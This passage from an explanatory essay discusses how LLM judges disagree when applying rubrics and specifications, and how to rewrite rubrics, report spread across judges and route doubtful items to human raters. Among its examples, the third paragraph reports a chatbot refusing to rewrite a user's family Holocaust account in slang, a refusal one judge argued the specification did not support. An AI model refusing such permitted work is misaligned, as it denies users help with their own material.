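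The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 per cent as a problem, Gemini 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. These figures imply that the judges split on about 42 per cent of the answers, almost the same share as in the invented example, where nothing was ambiguous.

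The judges' written reasons are therefore better evidence than the kappa. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Both judges applied the specification's requirement of factual accuracy but disagreed about whether an omission can violate it.

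In another case, a chatbot explained how a bank might assess loans, using a made-up example. Claude accepted this as education, while o3 treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer. In a third case, a user asked the chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the chatbot refused. Gemini defended the refusal, citing a principle that lets the chatbot push back politely. Claude objected that the specification allows users to transform their own material.

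Zhang and colleagues report that most disagreements came from differences of interpretation like these, and that no judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude flagged more answers overall, so its strictness explains some of the disagreements. But the published rates imply that o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10 per cent of all answers, which Claude's strictness can't explain. Some of that 10 per cent could still be noise.

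The study does not settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues did not revise the specification to see whether the judges then agreed, nor did they collect several human ratings of the disputed answers. They also caution that gaps in a specification may not be the only reason models behave differently, since the models' training differs too. They designed the requests to create conflict, so judges would probably disagree less often about ordinary messages. The method still works well for finding passages that need clarifying, because each dispute points to a particular phrase.

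### Rewriting the rubric

Clarifying a definition can make people and models agree more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people sort texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. When they clarified a set of instructions that had been too vague, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

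Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that rewriting can also increase agreement among judges alone. Without using human labels, they had Claude Opus 5.5 break rubrics into separate clauses and rewrite the ones on which five judges disagreed most. On ratings of news summaries, the judges' alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen other clauses left it at about 0.57, so the contested clauses seem to have been unclear to the judges.

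Agreement with human experts didn't improve. The rank correlation between the panel and the experts changed by −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the rewriting's effects on both kinds of agreement fell short of the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

The two studies' results probably differ because of who received the new instructions. In the political science study, people and models both used the clearer version. Han and Kim compared their judges with experts who had rated the summaries under the original rubric, and the model that rewrote the rubric had no information about how those experts had understood it. Adding "polite formulas do not count" to an emotionality rubric may make a panel unanimous, but it is also a choice about what to measure. Human raters need the same instruction before their labels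 can be used to check whether the judges apply it properly.

Some uncertainty will remain however the rubric is rewritten. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is fuzzy. A rubric can settle whether stock polite phrases count as emotional, but it can't so easily specify how warm a message must be before it counts. A numerical scale suits that second question better than a yes or no.

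An unclear rubric may also produce no disagreement among the judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that failed to name a citation. Three examiners and three model judges all noticed the omission, but the marking rules didn't specify how many marks to deduct for it. On three disputed marks of this kind, one examiner was always strict and the other two were always generous, while all three models chose the middle band. A panel of only the models would have been unanimous, so its ratings would not have revealed the gap in the rules.

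*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave six judges 1,345 comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't specify which mattered more. Depending on the judge, between 9 and 81 per cent of the verdicts named a winner that the rubric didn't support. A confident verdict doesn't prove that the definition is clear, so researchers should also test the rubric on hard cases they write themselves.

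### When people disagree too

The idea that disagreement carries information is older than language-model judges. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the variation between human labels is genuine, because some tasks are subjective and some items have several plausible answers. Dataset builders have usually treated this variation as noise and removed it by majority vote, which affects the data, the models trained on it and the tests of those models.

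There is a strong case for reporting disagreement about emotionality. If 45 of 100 readers find a message emotional, a label of "unemotional" loses most of what the researcher learned. But Guerdan and colleagues show in their work on rating indeterminacy that even the 45 per cent can be hard to interpret when more than one rating is reasonable.

Suppose people split evenly over whether "so happy to hear from you" is emotional. Half of them may be sure that it is and the other half sure that it isn't, or everybody may think that both answers are defensible and pick one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced yes/no answers alone can't distinguish these two cases, even if the raters never make mistakes.

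Researchers can distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who each find both yes and no reasonable by letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it. If raters could mark more than one answer, half would mark yes and half no in the first case, and everyone would mark both in the second. In simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item that forced raters to choose one answer.

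When a case has more than one reasonable answer, people and models can choose differently, as Guerdan and colleagues found. Researchers should therefore ask the judge for every answer it considers reasonable before they call its standard unusual.

It is less clear how well models' disagreement tracks people's. Nakamura and colleagues found that their models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people, and they treat such disagreement as a useful sign of ambiguity. However, the human coders were the three researchers, whose similar training may have affected which texts divided them. In Kohli's study of nine judges, the correlation between model and human disagreement was only 0.301. Disagreement among models can help researchers find messages that may divide readers, but it can't replace asking the readers.

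Another approach is to ask a single model how people would divide. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and emotion in online posts. If a share *p* of people say yes, the variance of their labels is:

p(1 − p)

The variance of the human ratings is largest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. The study correlated it with the variance implied by each model's prediction. The table compares the best result from any language model with the result from DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the study on thousands of human ratings.

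| Does the post express this kind of emotion? | Best language model | Small model trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The predictions give some indication of which posts divide people, but they aren't accurate enough to replace human ratings of an important message. People wrote the posts, so the predictions could be more or less accurate for chatbots' messages.

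Asking a model what percentage of people would say yes nearly always predicted disagreement better than asking it ten times for the likeliest label and counting the answers. Repeating a yes/no question to one judge is therefore a poor way to estimate how readers would split.

Models trained to reason through problems with definite answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse than ordinary chat models on the items that divided people most. In a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. The chat models did better when asked to think step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

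### Publishing the spread

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish every judge's label for every message. Others can then apply a different voting rule, drop a judge or find the messages on which the judges disagree. A summary such as "two of three judges said yes" should name the judges, because a lone yes from C, who is lenient, is much weaker evidence than a lone yes from A, who is strict. It also shouldn't convert the votes to "67 per cent emotional", which readers could easily take as a forecast of what people would say.

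For comparisons between chatbots, a range across judges is often more useful. Each of the invented judges gives Y a higher rate than X, by between 5.8 and 7.0 points. The separate ranges obscure this difference because they overlap heavily, running from 13.6 to 43.0 per cent for X and from 19.4 to 49.5 per cent for Y. It is better to publish the range of the difference, because the judges' severity mostly cancels out of it.

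A range across judges is not a confidence interval, though, and the true gap of 10 points lies well outside this one.

Nakamura and colleagues propose another kind of range, ambiguity-aware bounds, which uses disagreement between models to allow for texts with no single correct label. A crude version counts every split message first as a no and then as a yes. For X, this gives a range of 9.2 to 50.5 per cent. The range is so wide because the splits in this example come from the judges' errors, so it makes sense to correct for the judges' severity and replace poor judges before calculating such bounds.

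### Sending doubtful messages to people

Researchers can also use doubt to decide which messages people should label. If the judges' mistakes were independent, people who correctly labelled all of X's split messages would read 41 of every 100 messages and fix nearly all the errors. If the judges differed only in severity, people would read 29, and about 3 of the other 71 labels would still be wrong. Real judges share mistakes, as the wrong unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study show, so people should check some unanimous messages too.

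If the goal is only to estimate X's rate, people can label a random sample of the messages on which the judges disagree. All three judges say yes to 9.2 per cent of X's messages, and they disagree on 41 per cent. If people find emotion in 26 per cent of the sample, the estimated rate is 9.2 + 0.26 × 41, or about 20 per cent.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method with a statistical guarantee. It accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough, and otherwise passes the item to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the method gives no verdict, and researchers can send the item to people.

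Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident when asked directly how sure they were, and so had each judge imitate several people instead. For each person, the judge sees a few of that person's past preferences and then picks an answer. Confidence is the average probability the judge gives the winning answer across these imitations, so it falls when the imitations disagree.

To choose the confidence threshold, the researchers start near certainty and lower it step by step, using items that people have labelled. At each step they calculate a cautious upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority, and they stop before the limit exceeds the error rate they are willing to accept, α. The method then guarantees that:

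P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it is confident enough) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee can fail if the labelled items happen to be unrepresentative, but researchers also set the probability of failure, which was 10 per cent in these tests.

On pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90 per cent agreement, the method gave a verdict on 55.7 per cent of pairs and met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 90 per cent gave a verdict on 89.6 per cent of pairs but met the target in only 42.0 per cent of trials. On chatbot replies, with a target of 85 per cent, the method gave a verdict on 63.2 per cent of pairs.

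The guarantee therefore leaves many items without verdicts. These items tended to be harder for people. On average, 81.5 per cent of human raters chose the majority answer on them, compared with 90.2 per cent on the others. Still, 81.5 per cent is a fairly clear majority, so many of the items without verdicts were probably difficult for the judges rather than ambiguous.

The method relies on each judge's confidence and never compares different judges' verdicts. A judge that confidently rates every stock polite phrase as emotional would keep those messages from reaching human raters, even though a second judge might have rated them differently. The calibration sample would limit how many mistakes get through overall, but those mistakes could all be of one kind.

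Rare behaviours are a problem here, as they are for the alternative annotator test. A judge that labels every message "no" with high confidence could satisfy a 90 per cent guarantee without finding any claims of sentience. For personhood, researchers would need separate guarantees for the judge's yes and no verdicts, and enough labelled examples of real claims. Jung and colleagues tested only preferences between two replies, where neither answer is rare.

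### When a study needs one number

A developer tracking its chatbot from month to month can't work with a folder of split votes, and a paper that compares ten chatbots needs a column of figures. This is a fair objection to reporting only disagreement, but a study can publish a main figure and the spread together. The main figure depends on a rule for split messages, and the choice of rule can matter enormously:

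| A message counts as emotional if | X (true rate 20%) | Y (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges say yes | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| At least two say yes | 20.9% | 29.5% |
| At least one says yes | 50.5% | 56.7% |

The specification stress test shows the same sensitivity with real judges. On the requests where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time when a majority of judges had to flag an answer to fail it, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's flag was enough.

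Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, and base it on how the number will be used. A team that wants to catch every possible claim of sentience for human review can count a flag from any judge. A team that wants to estimate how often ordinary readers would see emotion should correct the rate using labels from those readers.

In the invented example, Y ranks above X under all three rules, so a reader can rely on the ranking without deciding which rule is right. The rate is much less certain. A study that reports "20.9 per cent" for X should at least state that the figure is a majority vote and give each judge's rate beside it. If the ranking had changed with the rule, the study should have reported that the chatbots can't be ranked until researchers decide what counts as emotional.
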